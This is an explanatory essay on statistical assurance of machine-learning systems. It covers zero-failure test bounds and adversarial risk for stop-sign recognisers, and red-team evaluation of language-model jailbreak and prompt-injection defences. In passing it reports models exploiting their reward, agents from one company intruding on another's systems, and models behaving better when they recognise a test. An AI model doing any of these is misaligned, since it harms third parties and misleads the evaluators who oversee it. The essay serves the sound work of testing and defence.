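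California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, his office claims that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to run them in a flawed test environment. No court has tested the allegation. If it is true, OpenAI's role resembles that of the car maker who knowingly fits the cheap camera.

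### What the three criteria give

| Case | Malice | Direction of harm | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image that fools a classifier | Only if somebody made or placed it to cause a failure | From surroundings to recogniser, then from car to people | None from nature; an attacker can adapt |
| Wrong training data | Only if somebody corrupted it to cause harm | From data supplier to model, then from model to users | None from honest error; an attacker can adapt |
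| Curious user | No | From system to others, if anyone uses the output | Yes, by rewording |
| Developer who ships a known weakness | No, but accepts the risk | From system to users | Rarely, though the developer may respond to acceptance tests |
| Model that exploits its reward | No | From model to its task, sometimes to outsiders | Yes, in training and often within a task |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Apparently not | From OpenAI's system to Hugging Face's | Yes |

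An analyst who classified faults by malice would group the last four cases with the accidents, although the source adapts in three of them. The direction of harm depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. The July incident was a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system did the harm, and a security failure for Hugging Face, whose system was harmed. Both descriptions are correct, but an engineer can't use either to predict whether ordinary test results will hold.

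### Why adaptation matters for test results

Adaptation affects whether test results will hold. Let *F* be the set of inputs on which the recogniser fails, and let *Q* be the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that occur in use. The failure rate is *Q*(*F*), the probability that an input drawn from *Q* belongs to *F*. Testers estimate it by drawing a sample that resembles *Q* and counting the failures. The estimate applies to later use only if *Q* stays the same and, in particular, does not shift towards *F*.

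Suppose that a small white patch can land in 10,000 places on a stop sign, and that exactly one of them makes the recogniser miss the sign. A test with 1,000 random placements has about a 90% chance of finding no failure. If the patch is snow that lands at random, the true failure rate is one in 10,000, so the clean result is nearly right. An attacker with a copy of the recogniser can try every place, find the one that works and use it each time. The failure rate on the signs that the attacker alters then approaches 100%, because the attacker has changed *Q* while *F* has stayed the same.

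Repairs also help less against an attacker who can adapt. If covering any one of ten places on a sign makes the system miss it, and snow is equally likely to cover each place, fixing nine reduces the failures from snow by 90%. An attacker needs only the tenth, so the repair adds some time to the attacker's search but may not prevent any attacks.

The argument does not depend on malice, so it also applies to a curious user who rewords a question and to a training process that finds a new way to earn the reward. It does not apply to every change in *Q*. The recogniser will meet more snow in January than in June, but snow falls regardless of how well the recogniser handles it, so engineers can measure winter conditions and correct the estimate. If they correct for an attacker's latest method, the attacker may change it again.

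### Objections to the adaptation criterion

Attackers adapt to different degrees, which a yes-or-no entry in a table can't show. Somebody who copies a published sticker design and never checks whether it works on a real car is malicious but hardly adapts. Most of the published attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars had no effect, and a person who gave up after such a failure would pose little threat. An attacker who owns the same model of car and practises on it for a month is much more dangerous. Engineers therefore have to state how many attempts they expect an attacker to make, what the attacker can learn from each, and whether the attacker can keep learning after the system is in use.

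People without malice adapt too. Drivers may pay less attention once they find that the car usually stops by itself, and pedestrians may step into the road more readily. This can make failures more harmful than the test suggested. Adaptation can also make failures rarer, for instance if drivers learn that the car misses signs in snow and take over in bad weather. The criterion therefore needs to distinguish adaptation that leads to failures from adaptation that avoids them. An attacker seeks failures out, while ordinary users may adapt in either way, and engineers can often find out which by observing them.

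Courts and incident responders still need to know whether a fault was malicious, whatever engineers decide about test statistics. The evidence they need can differ from the evidence that supports assurance. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can help to rebut a charge of recklessness. Such a record is evidence of what the managers knew and considered, but it does not show that the remaining safeguards would work.

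Whether an intruder is malicious affects what responders should expect next. Cameron writes in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face believed for five days that it was under criminal attack. A criminal might sell stolen passwords or come back with a different method. Once OpenAI identified the agents as its own, Hugging Face was dealing with a known company that could stop them and explain what they had been doing. But some of the response was the same as for any intruder. Hugging Face closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials before it knew whose agents they were.

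### One weakness open to both kinds of fault

A single internal fault can expose a system to both accidents and attacks. Avižienis and colleagues point out the similarity between an intrusion and a physical disturbance that "exploits" a lack of shielding. A computer without shielding may go wrong because of natural radiation or because somebody aims a transmitter at it. Better shielding helps against both. An engineer can measure the strength and frequency of natural radiation to show that the shielding is good enough against it, but has to decide how powerful a transmitter an attacker could obtain and how close the attacker could bring it.

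The stop-sign recogniser's dependence on the top of the octagon is a weakness of this kind. Developers could retrain it on pictures in which snow, leaves or plain patches cover different parts of the sign, so that it learns to use the rest of the outline and the lettering. Lin and colleagues expect some work on general robustness to benefit both safety and security, but warn that fixing a safety flaw may open a new security hole. For example, the retrained model might rely so much on the lettering that a small sticker over one letter makes it miss the sign.

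To support a claim that the retrained model can recognize signs in snow, the developers could collect pictures from a typical winter and count the signs it misses. To support a claim that it resists stickers, they would need people to search the retrained model for new weak spots, because an attack designed for the old model may fail for reasons that the next attacker can avoid. The winter pictures would still help those people, since every missed sign is a hint about where to put the sticker.

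## Testing for accidental failures

Developers can estimate *Q*(*F*), the sign recogniser's failure rate under its operational profile, by counting the signs it misses in pictures taken over a winter. Snow does not adapt to the recogniser, so the estimate can hold for later use, and engineers can calculate how many failure-free tests they need to support a particular claim.

### The zero-failure bound

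Suppose each trial is one approach to one stop sign, chosen at random from the approaches that the car will make in use, and the recogniser misses the sign with probability *p*. If the trials are independent, it finds the sign in all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The more trials there are, the less likely a poor recogniser is to get through without a miss. Engineers often want enough trials to bring that probability down to 5%, so they solve

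(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, this is roughly 3 ÷ *p*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

| Claim: the recogniser misses fewer than | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 sign in 10 | 29 |
| 1 sign in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 sign in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 sign in a million | About 3 million |

Nine clean trials, the number in Riya and colleagues' test, support only the claim that the recogniser misses fewer than 28% of signs.

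Engineers say that such a test gives 95% confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that this means a clean test would happen at most 5% of the time if the failure rate were above the bound. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely a good recogniser was before the test.

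If the recogniser misses one sign, the claim of one in 1,000 needs about 4,740 trials in total instead of 2,995. If developers repair the recogniser after the miss, strictly they must start counting again, because the repaired version is a new recogniser.

### Where testing alone stops being feasible

A car maker can test a few thousand approaches to stop signs. Aircraft makers face a much stricter target, because regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the working life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which requires a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

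They then apply the rule that a system that has run for *n* hours without failing, and about which nothing else is known, has about a 50–50 chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Assuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes about 10⁹ hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still last more than a century. The 95% bound is stricter than even odds, so it would take about three times as long.

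The rule follows from treating every failure rate as equally likely before the test. After *n* clean trials, the probability of another *n* is then (*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 1), which is just over a half. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative way to express ignorance, gives more weight to very low and very high rates and makes the same probability about 71%. Zhao and colleagues warn that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of prior.

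Road tests have the same difficulty. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers, and 27.5 billion miles to show that they are a hundred times safer.

### Adding confidence in the design

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference represents this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete distribution, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the developers' goal. Many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that leaves the least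 confidence in the reliability claim after the test.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, when a test is clean, this most pessimistic prior puts all its weight on two failure rates, the goal and a rate just above the claimed bound. Suppose the goal for the recogniser is one miss in 10,000 and the claimed bound is one in 1,000. An assessor with 90% prior confidence starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. Each clean trial multiplies the odds by 0.9999 ÷ 0.999, or about 1.0009. For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes 830 clean trials instead of 2,995. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs about 5,710.

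The same calculation for self-driving cars reduces the 275 million miles of testing to 69 million if the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and raises it to 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible level.

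Bloomfield and Rushby give a rougher rule. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. They combine this with bootstrapping, in which the maker releases a few copies first and uses their record to justify a larger fleet. If the first year's copies will run for 100,000 hours in total, 10,000 hours of testing without failure is enough to release them. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping from test results alone, though he accepts it when justified prior confidence supports it. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him that early users bear a higher risk than later ones, but they consider this acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage.

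All these reductions in testing depend on the prior confidence, which must come from evidence about the design, such as the verification of a simple backup system that contains no machine learning. If the 90% is unfounded, the 830 trials do not support the claim. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown how to justify prior confidence strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars. Their method also never supports a bound below the developers' goal, however many clean miles the cars drive, because the assessor has offered no reason to believe in anything better.

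### What one failure costs

Conservative inference requires relatively few test miles if no failure occurs, but many more after a failure. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim of about four deaths per billion miles when one death has already occurred. A classical test requires 243 million miles to support the claim, while the conservative method requires 3.9 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

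*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that how much a failure lowers an assessor's confidence also depends on how much the log records. The paper analyses a safety monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car's plan, and that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. In the paper's example, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after a long run without failures, and then the monitor fails once.

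If the log records a failure but not its type, a finite number of further successes restores the assessor's confidence. If the log also records the type, and the assessor can only put a lower limit on the total failure rate, no number of successes is enough. This is because the assessor's beliefs allow a pessimistic prior in which a good monitor never makes that type of mistake, so under this prior a single instance proves that the monitor is not good. Evidence that even good monitors occasionally make both types of mistake rules out this prior, and further successes can then restore confidence. This may still take about 10¹³ further classifications, roughly a thousand times as many as in the calculation that ignores failure types.

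The infinite requirement depends on an extreme prior that nobody has to believe, but the comparison shows that leaving out a detail can make a supposedly cautious calculation too optimistic. When the log doesn't record which failures were false alarms and which were missed dangers, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every possible mix and use the lowest result.

### A reliability model for classifiers

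Counts of successes and failures do not measure how close the recogniser came to failing. It may find a stop sign in one photograph but miss it when a few pixels change. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents a four-step method that combines the operational profile with measurements of how the model behaves around each recorded input.

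1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all pictures in a cell should have the same true label. This relies on an observation about real image collections, that pictures with different labels lie at least some minimum distance apart. Dong and colleagues estimate the distance from the data.
2. Estimate how often an input will fall into each cell in use. They spread a little probability around each recorded picture and add it all up, a technique called kernel density estimation. Cells near many recorded pictures receive more weight.
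3. Measure robustness by feeding the model random inputs from each cell and counting its mistakes. A labelled picture in the cell supplies the right answer. If there is none, the majority of the model's own answers decides. If a cell contains pictures with different labels, they assume that the model always fails there.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its weight and add the results.

The sum is the probability that the model misclassifies a random input:

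*Q*(*F*) = *Q*₁*f*₁ + *Q*₂*f*₂ + … + *Q*ₘ*f*ₘ

Here *Q*ᵢ is the probability that an input falls into cell *i*, and *f*ᵢ is the failure rate within that cell.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The model misclassified 1.8% of ordinary test points. Its average failure rate over all cells was 0.30%, but weighting the cells by the profile raised this to 0.4891%, because the mistakes lay near the border between the two classes, where many inputs fell. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.4899% on the weighted rate. Its formula gives that bound only if the number printed as the variance is the standard deviation. If the number is a variance, the bound should be about 0.9%.

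Photographs have far too many possible cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each picture into a short list of numbers, estimate the profile from these lists, and test a random sample of cells. They used this version in a simulated water tank, where an underwater robot had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Adversarial training lowered the estimated probability of misclassification.

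Dong and colleagues also tested a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, including a stop sign. Adversarial training reduced the detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warned that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the detector less reliable. These case studies show that engineers can carry out the calculation on real images. To check the estimates' accuracy, engineers would have to compare them with failure counts from later use.

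Dong and colleagues acknowledge several remaining difficulties. A modest number of photographs gives only a rough estimate of the operational profile, and developers often collect similar numbers of photographs of each kind of sign, however common it is on the road, so that the model learns them all. Nobody knows how natural variations such as lighting are distributed within a cell, so the method treats all inputs there as equally likely. Mistakes within a cell can be so rare that finding them takes a great deal of computing. The method also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which Dong and colleagues call hard to justify in practice.

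### Judging each result

A test also needs a correct way to decide whether each answer is right. The majority vote used in empty cells can be badly wrong. Suppose no labelled picture lies near the red octagon with the letters KFC. If the recogniser calls every picture in that cell a stop sign, the vote treats "stop sign" as the right answer, and the cell's failure rate is measured as zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is unreliable wherever the model does worse than guessing.

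When a recogniser misses a sign on the road, its log does not record the miss, so testers need a human reviewer or an accurate map to find it. An unnecessary intervention is harder to identify. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after the car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Testers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, usually in a simulation, which may be wrong.

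The judge's mistakes directly affect the bound. If reviewers notice only half of the misses, 2,995 trials without a recorded miss support an upper bound of two misses per 1,000 trials instead of one.

### Trials that resemble each other

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ requires independent trials. Successive frames from a camera are nearly identical, so 3,000 frames, which last 100 seconds at 30 frames per second, may amount to only a few independent trials. Even separate signs can share the conditions that cause failures. Suppose it snows on one day in thirty, at random, and the recogniser misses every sign on those days and none on the others, so that it misses one sign in thirty overall. Testers who drive past 300 signs a day for ten days will record 3,000 trials, but they have a 71% chance of seeing no snow and therefore no misses. If the trials were independent, recording no misses at that failure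 rate would be practically impossible.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined the assumption that tests are independent, using a nuclear power plant's safety-protection system. They found that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an undesirably high failure rate can be very likely to pass a long test. They instead build the assessor's doubts about independence into the calculation.

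Salako and Muhammad calculate the worst-case confidence that failure-free trials justify in a vehicle classifier. This confidence rises at first as trials accumulate, but if the assessor has any doubt that the trials are independent, it eventually falls towards zero. This happens because a very long run without failures is more likely from a bad classifier in easy conditions than from a good one that occasionally fails at random. The fall comes later when the doubt is small. Testers can reduce the doubt by spreading trials over many days, routes and kinds of weather, but not by adding hours on the same sunny road.

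### Changing software and conditions

Statistical bounds apply to later use only if the conditions of use resemble those of the test. Bloomfield and Rushby say that valid statistical testing is very demanding even for a failure rate of one in 1,000, partly because engineers must rule out gradual changes inside the system, such as a build-up of stored data. An attacker can change the conditions of use on purpose, so attack tests need a different analysis. Without an attacker, the usual causes of change are new software and new surroundings. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant changes of either kind.

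Developers of self-driving cars update the software while they test it. Zhao and colleagues studied 51 months of road tests by the self-driving car company Waymo, which included 528 disengagements, when a human driver took over. They forecast the distance to the next disengagement with reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in the distance between failures. Their forecasts differed, though less so after the team corrected them for past errors. The best estimate was then a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such forecasts help a company plan its tests, but Zhao and colleagues reject them as evidence that serious failures are rare enough, because the latest update may have made the car much worse and the earlier record would not show it.

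Distribution shift, a change in a system's surroundings, may alter only how often familiar conditions occur. Suppose the recogniser misses one sign in 2,000 in clear weather and one in 50 in snow. If snow affects 1% of approaches, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.0007, which meets a target of one in 1,000. In a region where snow affects 10% of approaches, the rate is about 0.0025 and the same recogniser misses the target. Engineers can work this out without another test if they know the separate rates for clear weather and snow, but not if they know only the overall rate.

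*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) builds this idea into a method for data from cars in use. It divides driving conditions into situations, such as a rainy night with little wind, and keeps a separate record for each. Each record includes an uncertainty of *W* ÷ (*N* + *W*), where *N* is the number of observations and *W* is usually 2 when each result is either a success or a failure. The uncertainty is 100% with no observations, 20% after eight and 0.1% after 1,998. If the car estimates a 70% chance that it is raining, 0.7 of the observation goes to the rainy situations and 0.3 to the dry ones.

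They applied the method to YOLOv12, a recent object detector, after training it on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. The separate records showed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden. Their detailed results are for detecting people and include no failure rates for road signs.

Benchmarks of common corruptions such as *CURE-TSR* provide part of the evidence for such a calculation, but they do not measure how often a particular car will encounter each level of snow, blur or darkness. A large drop in accuracy may therefore matter in one place and hardly at all in another. Testers can use a smaller set of winter photographs to check whether artificial snow affects the recogniser differently from real snow.

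Finer divisions require more data. Three conditions with two values each give eight situations, and ten such conditions give 1,024. Supporting a bound of one miss in 1,000 for each of the 1,024 situations separately would take about three million trials without a miss, and some combinations occur so rarely that a fleet might need years to collect enough. Herd and colleagues also assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within a situation, which is doubtful if "snow" includes both a light dusting and a completely covered sign. If a town introduces illuminated stop signs that are new to the recogniser, the old records contain no failure rate for them, so the engineers have to test again.

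## Testing against attackers

Engineers can drive through a winter and count how often snow hides a stop sign from the recogniser. They would learn very little about misleading stickers this way, because the people who put them up are rare and choose signs and stickers that are likely to fool it. Testers therefore act as attackers and try to make the recogniser fail. A successful attack reveals a weakness, but if their attacks fail, testers have to decide how strong that is as evidence that the recogniser is secure.

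### From the average to the worst case

Let fail(*x*) be 1 if the recogniser gets picture *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The failure rate that testers estimate for accidents is an average (E, for expected value) over pictures drawn from the operational profile *Q*:

*Q*(*F*) = E[fail(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *Q*

A threat model limits what the attacker can do to each picture. Let *T*(*x*) be the set of all versions of *x* that it allows, such as the same stop sign with one hand-sized white sticker anywhere on it. The attacker needs only one version that works, so the formula now contains a maximum:

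*R* = E[max fail(*x′*)], with *x* drawn from *Q* and *x′* ranging over *T*(*x*)

The maximum is 1 if any allowed version fools the recogniser and 0 if none does, so *R* is the share of ordinary pictures that a perfect attacker could alter to fool it. If 60% of signs each have exactly one sticker position out of 10,000 that fools the recogniser, and the rest have none, a randomly placed sticker causes a failure 0.006% of the time, but *R* is 60%.

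*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls this quantity the adversarial risk. It also defines a stricter worst-case risk, the greatest loss on any input that can occur. To compute it, testers would have to search every possible picture and know the right answer for each, but supplying those answers is the job they trained the model to do. Testers who make only small changes to a labelled picture avoid this problem because the label still holds.

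The value of *R* depends heavily on the threat model. If the attacker may cover the whole sign, *R* is 100% for any camera. If the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, the result has little bearing on stickers. *R* is still an average over *Q*, so it describes an attacker who does not choose the junction or the weather. An attacker who can wait for low sun at a badly lit junction may succeed more often than *R* suggests.

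### The missing probability of an attack

To get an overall failure rate, an engineer would have to multiply the failure rate under attack by the probability of an attack. Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2011) consider such probabilities dubious when the attackers are unknown and intelligent, because the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. Engineers can use weather records to estimate the probability of snow, but they do not know whether somebody in the next town is cutting out stickers. They can still assign a probability to it, but counting more ordinary journeys will not correct that estimate, and it may change as soon as someone publishes a sticker design that works.

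Insurers can price the risk of burglary, even though burglars are intelligent opponents, because they have records of many burglaries and burglars' methods mostly change slowly. The maker of a new recogniser has no such records, so testers usually leave out the probability of an attack and report the results of attacks by a stated kind of attacker.

### What a failed attack establishes

A sticker that makes the recogniser miss a sign proves that the weakness exists, and other people can repeat the test. An attack that fails proves much less. Suppose that an attack method *a* turns each picture *x* into one allowed version, *a*(*x*). The failure rate under that attack is

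*R̂*(*a*) = E[fail(*a*(*x*))] ≤ *R*

The failure rate measured with one attack *a* cannot exceed the adversarial risk *R*, because *a*(*x*) is only one of the versions of *x* over which the maximum runs. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the two the model's obscurity to that attack. An ordinary test estimates the average failure rate without bias, but a test with one attack underestimates the adversarial risk unless the attack is perfect, so measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness.

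For example, if testers attack 200 pictures and spoil 60, the recogniser is robust on at most 70% of them. If a better attack spoils 120, it is robust on at most 40%. Using more pictures with the weaker attack would make the 70% figure more precise, but no closer to the true robustness. If an attack spoils none of the 200, the zero-failure bound supports a claim that this attack works on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, but no claim about other attacks. The road tests by Wang and colleagues have the same limit, because the stickers were optimised on stand-in models rather than on the cars themselves.

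A defender who tests far more than an attacker may still miss the bug the attacker finds. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, Anderson (2008) imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours a year finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. Even at 100 million hours a year, the defender needs ten years to reach a billion hours, by which time the attacker has found about nine more bugs. A random search of that length has about a 63% chance of finding the attacker's first bug.

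Anderson points out that real bugs are related. If 90% of them are of one kind and a new tool removes that kind, they count as a single bug in this calculation. He also says that simple components contain too few bugs for the statistics to favour the attacker. A learned recogniser is not simple, and nobody can list all the pictures it gets wrong. Retraining would help most if it corrected a whole family of these errors at once, and much less if it corrected only the ones testers found.

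### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Many defences for image classifiers did well when their creators attacked them but badly when other people did. Uesato and colleagues retested five of these defences in 2018. They let the attacker change each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8 for the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 collection and by at most 2 for the larger ones in ImageNet.

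| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | Below 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | Below 47% |
| Non-differentiable processing | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Added randomness | ImageNet | 36% | Below 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |

Attack programs for image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which measures how the model's scores change when each pixel changes. A defence can hide or scramble the gradient without removing the pictures that fool the model. The attack then fails because it can't use the gradient to find those pictures, and the defence's developers may conclude that they have fixed the model. Adversarial training was the exception in this group. It originally scored lower than two of the other defences, but the stronger attack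 changed its score little.

In the same year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Their developers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee for a defined set of inputs. Seven relied on gradients that attackers could not use directly, but attackers can get around this. The two groups used different attacks and reached similar conclusions, so either result is less likely to be a quirk of one method.

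Defences for language models, the programs behind chatbots, have a similar record. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get past the model's restrictions. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads for a user. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences of both kinds, adapting their attacks to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although success rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority. Against two of the defences, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

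More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to beat the defences. The participants succeeded in every scenario where Nasr and colleagues compared them with fixed attacks, and the fixed attacks succeeded in none. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not exploited flaws in the scoring.

Nasr and colleagues consider tests of language-model defences worse than tests of image classifiers were ten years earlier. They attribute this to the difficulty of running good attacks. For image classifiers, a program that needed little computation could search for attacks better than any person, so a researcher could run a strong attack in an afternoon. Automated attacks on language models are slow, take a lot of computation, and routinely do worse than skilled people. Researchers therefore often test a new defence with a list of old attacks, or with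 a general-purpose program given little computing time. An old list mainly measures whether the defence stops attacks its developers could have read about beforehand.

The success rates above 90% do not measure how well the defences protect against casual attackers. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computing because they wanted to know whether a determined attacker could succeed, not how hard it would be. A defence that fails against such an attacker may still stop somebody who pastes in an old attack from a website. The 12 defences were also not a random sample, the tests differed between them, and the team tested each defence alone, whereas a real product may combine several.

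The record still affects how much weight to give a developer's own test. As an invented example, suppose that 90 of 100 new defences are weak, and that their developers' attacks miss the weakness in 70% of those. Then 63 weak defences pass along with the 10 sound ones, so about 86% of the defences that pass are weak.

### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, generalizes this kind of calculation. A red team is a group that attacks a system to test it. The paper is an unreviewed preprint from the research arm of a security company. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, so readers can recompute the main figures. The figures are correct, but interpreting them needs care in places.

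The calculation compares two hypotheses about a language model. Under one, the model is unsafe and gives harmful answers to a share *p* of the test prompts (the requests that testers send it). Under the other, the model is acceptable and does so half as often. If *n* independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

Testers multiply their earlier odds that the model is unsafe by Λ. A value of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a value near 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

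At a harm rate of 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds of the unsafe hypothesis by 0.99 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.995. After 138 clean prompts the odds halve, so a tester who started at even odds gives the unsafe hypothesis a probability of one in three. Reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts. AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 prompts, is large enough for either reduction.

The acceptable model in this comparison gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 200. If it never gave one, 69 clean prompts would be enough to halve the odds that the tested model is unacceptable. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 1% needs 299 clean prompts, by the zero-failure bound. A report that mentions only "138 clean prompts" therefore omits the most important part of the claim, which is what the testers compared the model with.

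Clean results lose their value quickly as the harm becomes rarer.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Effect of 520 clean prompts on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | Multiplied by 0.07 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | Multiplied by 0.77 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | Multiplied by 0.97 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | Multiplied by 0.997 |

If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000, someone who thinks a model is 50% likely to be unsafe would lower that estimate to about 44% after seeing 520 clean prompts. If the rate is one in 100,000, the same result changes the estimate almost not at all, because an unsafe model would nearly always produce it too. That rate can still matter, because a service that received ten million requests a day of the kind tested would give about 100 harmful answers daily.

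Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that may be rarer than this, she recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. She doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, since its true rate is largely unmeasured.

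Her claim that a clean result can outweigh a single failure is easy to misread. An unsafe model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, and the acceptable model would give between two and three. One harmful answer is fewer than expected from either model, so it also favours the acceptable one, only slightly less strongly than no harmful answers would. With 520 prompts, a single failure favours the acceptable model whenever the unsafe rate is above about 0.27%. The preprint mentions this reversal, but its abstract says only that a clean result can end up "outweighing a single reproduced failure". If the question is whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, one reproducible failure shows that it can, however many other prompts give clean results.

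The table also assumes that prompts are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of prompts that rephrase one another, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. If each group has ten prompts and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. Developers rarely publish enough detail for readers to make such corrections. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

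Even if a test finds no harmful outputs on one set of prompts, the harm rate on a different set could also be any size, unless testers have reason to think the two sets are similar. An attacker will look for prompts outside the tested set. Kaur measured a clear difference between two public benchmarks and ordinary users' requests, but she could not compare the benchmarks with real attacks because she knew of no large public collection of such attacks.

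### Why the attack success rate is not enough

Testers who adapt their attacks can learn far more from a single attempt than the table suggests. Kaur replaces the harm rate per prompt with two probabilities. One, *q*₁, is the chance that an attack campaign succeeds if the model is unsafe, and the other, *q*₀, is the chance that it succeeds if the model is acceptable. After one failed campaign,

Λ = (1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)

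If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, then a failed campaign reduces the odds that the tested model is unsafe by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of one in 1,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful output.

Now suppose that the campaign still beats 90% of unsafe models but also "beats" 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because the scorer counts vague or harmless answers as harmful. One failure then divides the odds by only 1.5, and five failures together are worth slightly less than one failure of the better campaign. If the two rates are equal, a failed campaign is worth nothing. Attack success rate alone does not reveal the difference, because both campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models. What matters is discrimination, the gap between the two probabilities. (A caption in the preprint says that two of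 these examples differ by two orders of magnitude, but the figures above give reductions of about nine and eight times.)

Each campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the previous answer. A second independent trial requires another person to start again without seeing the first person's notes. Kaur expects miscounting trials to be the most likely way for evaluators to make their own results look better than they are.

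Testers have to estimate both probabilities themselves, since the examples in the preprint are invented. To estimate *q*₁, they can run the campaign on a control, a model that they know to be unsafe. Estimating *q*₀ is harder, because they would need a model that they already know to be acceptable. Even with a good control, testers will overestimate *q*₁ if the model under test recognises that it is in a test and behaves better than usual.

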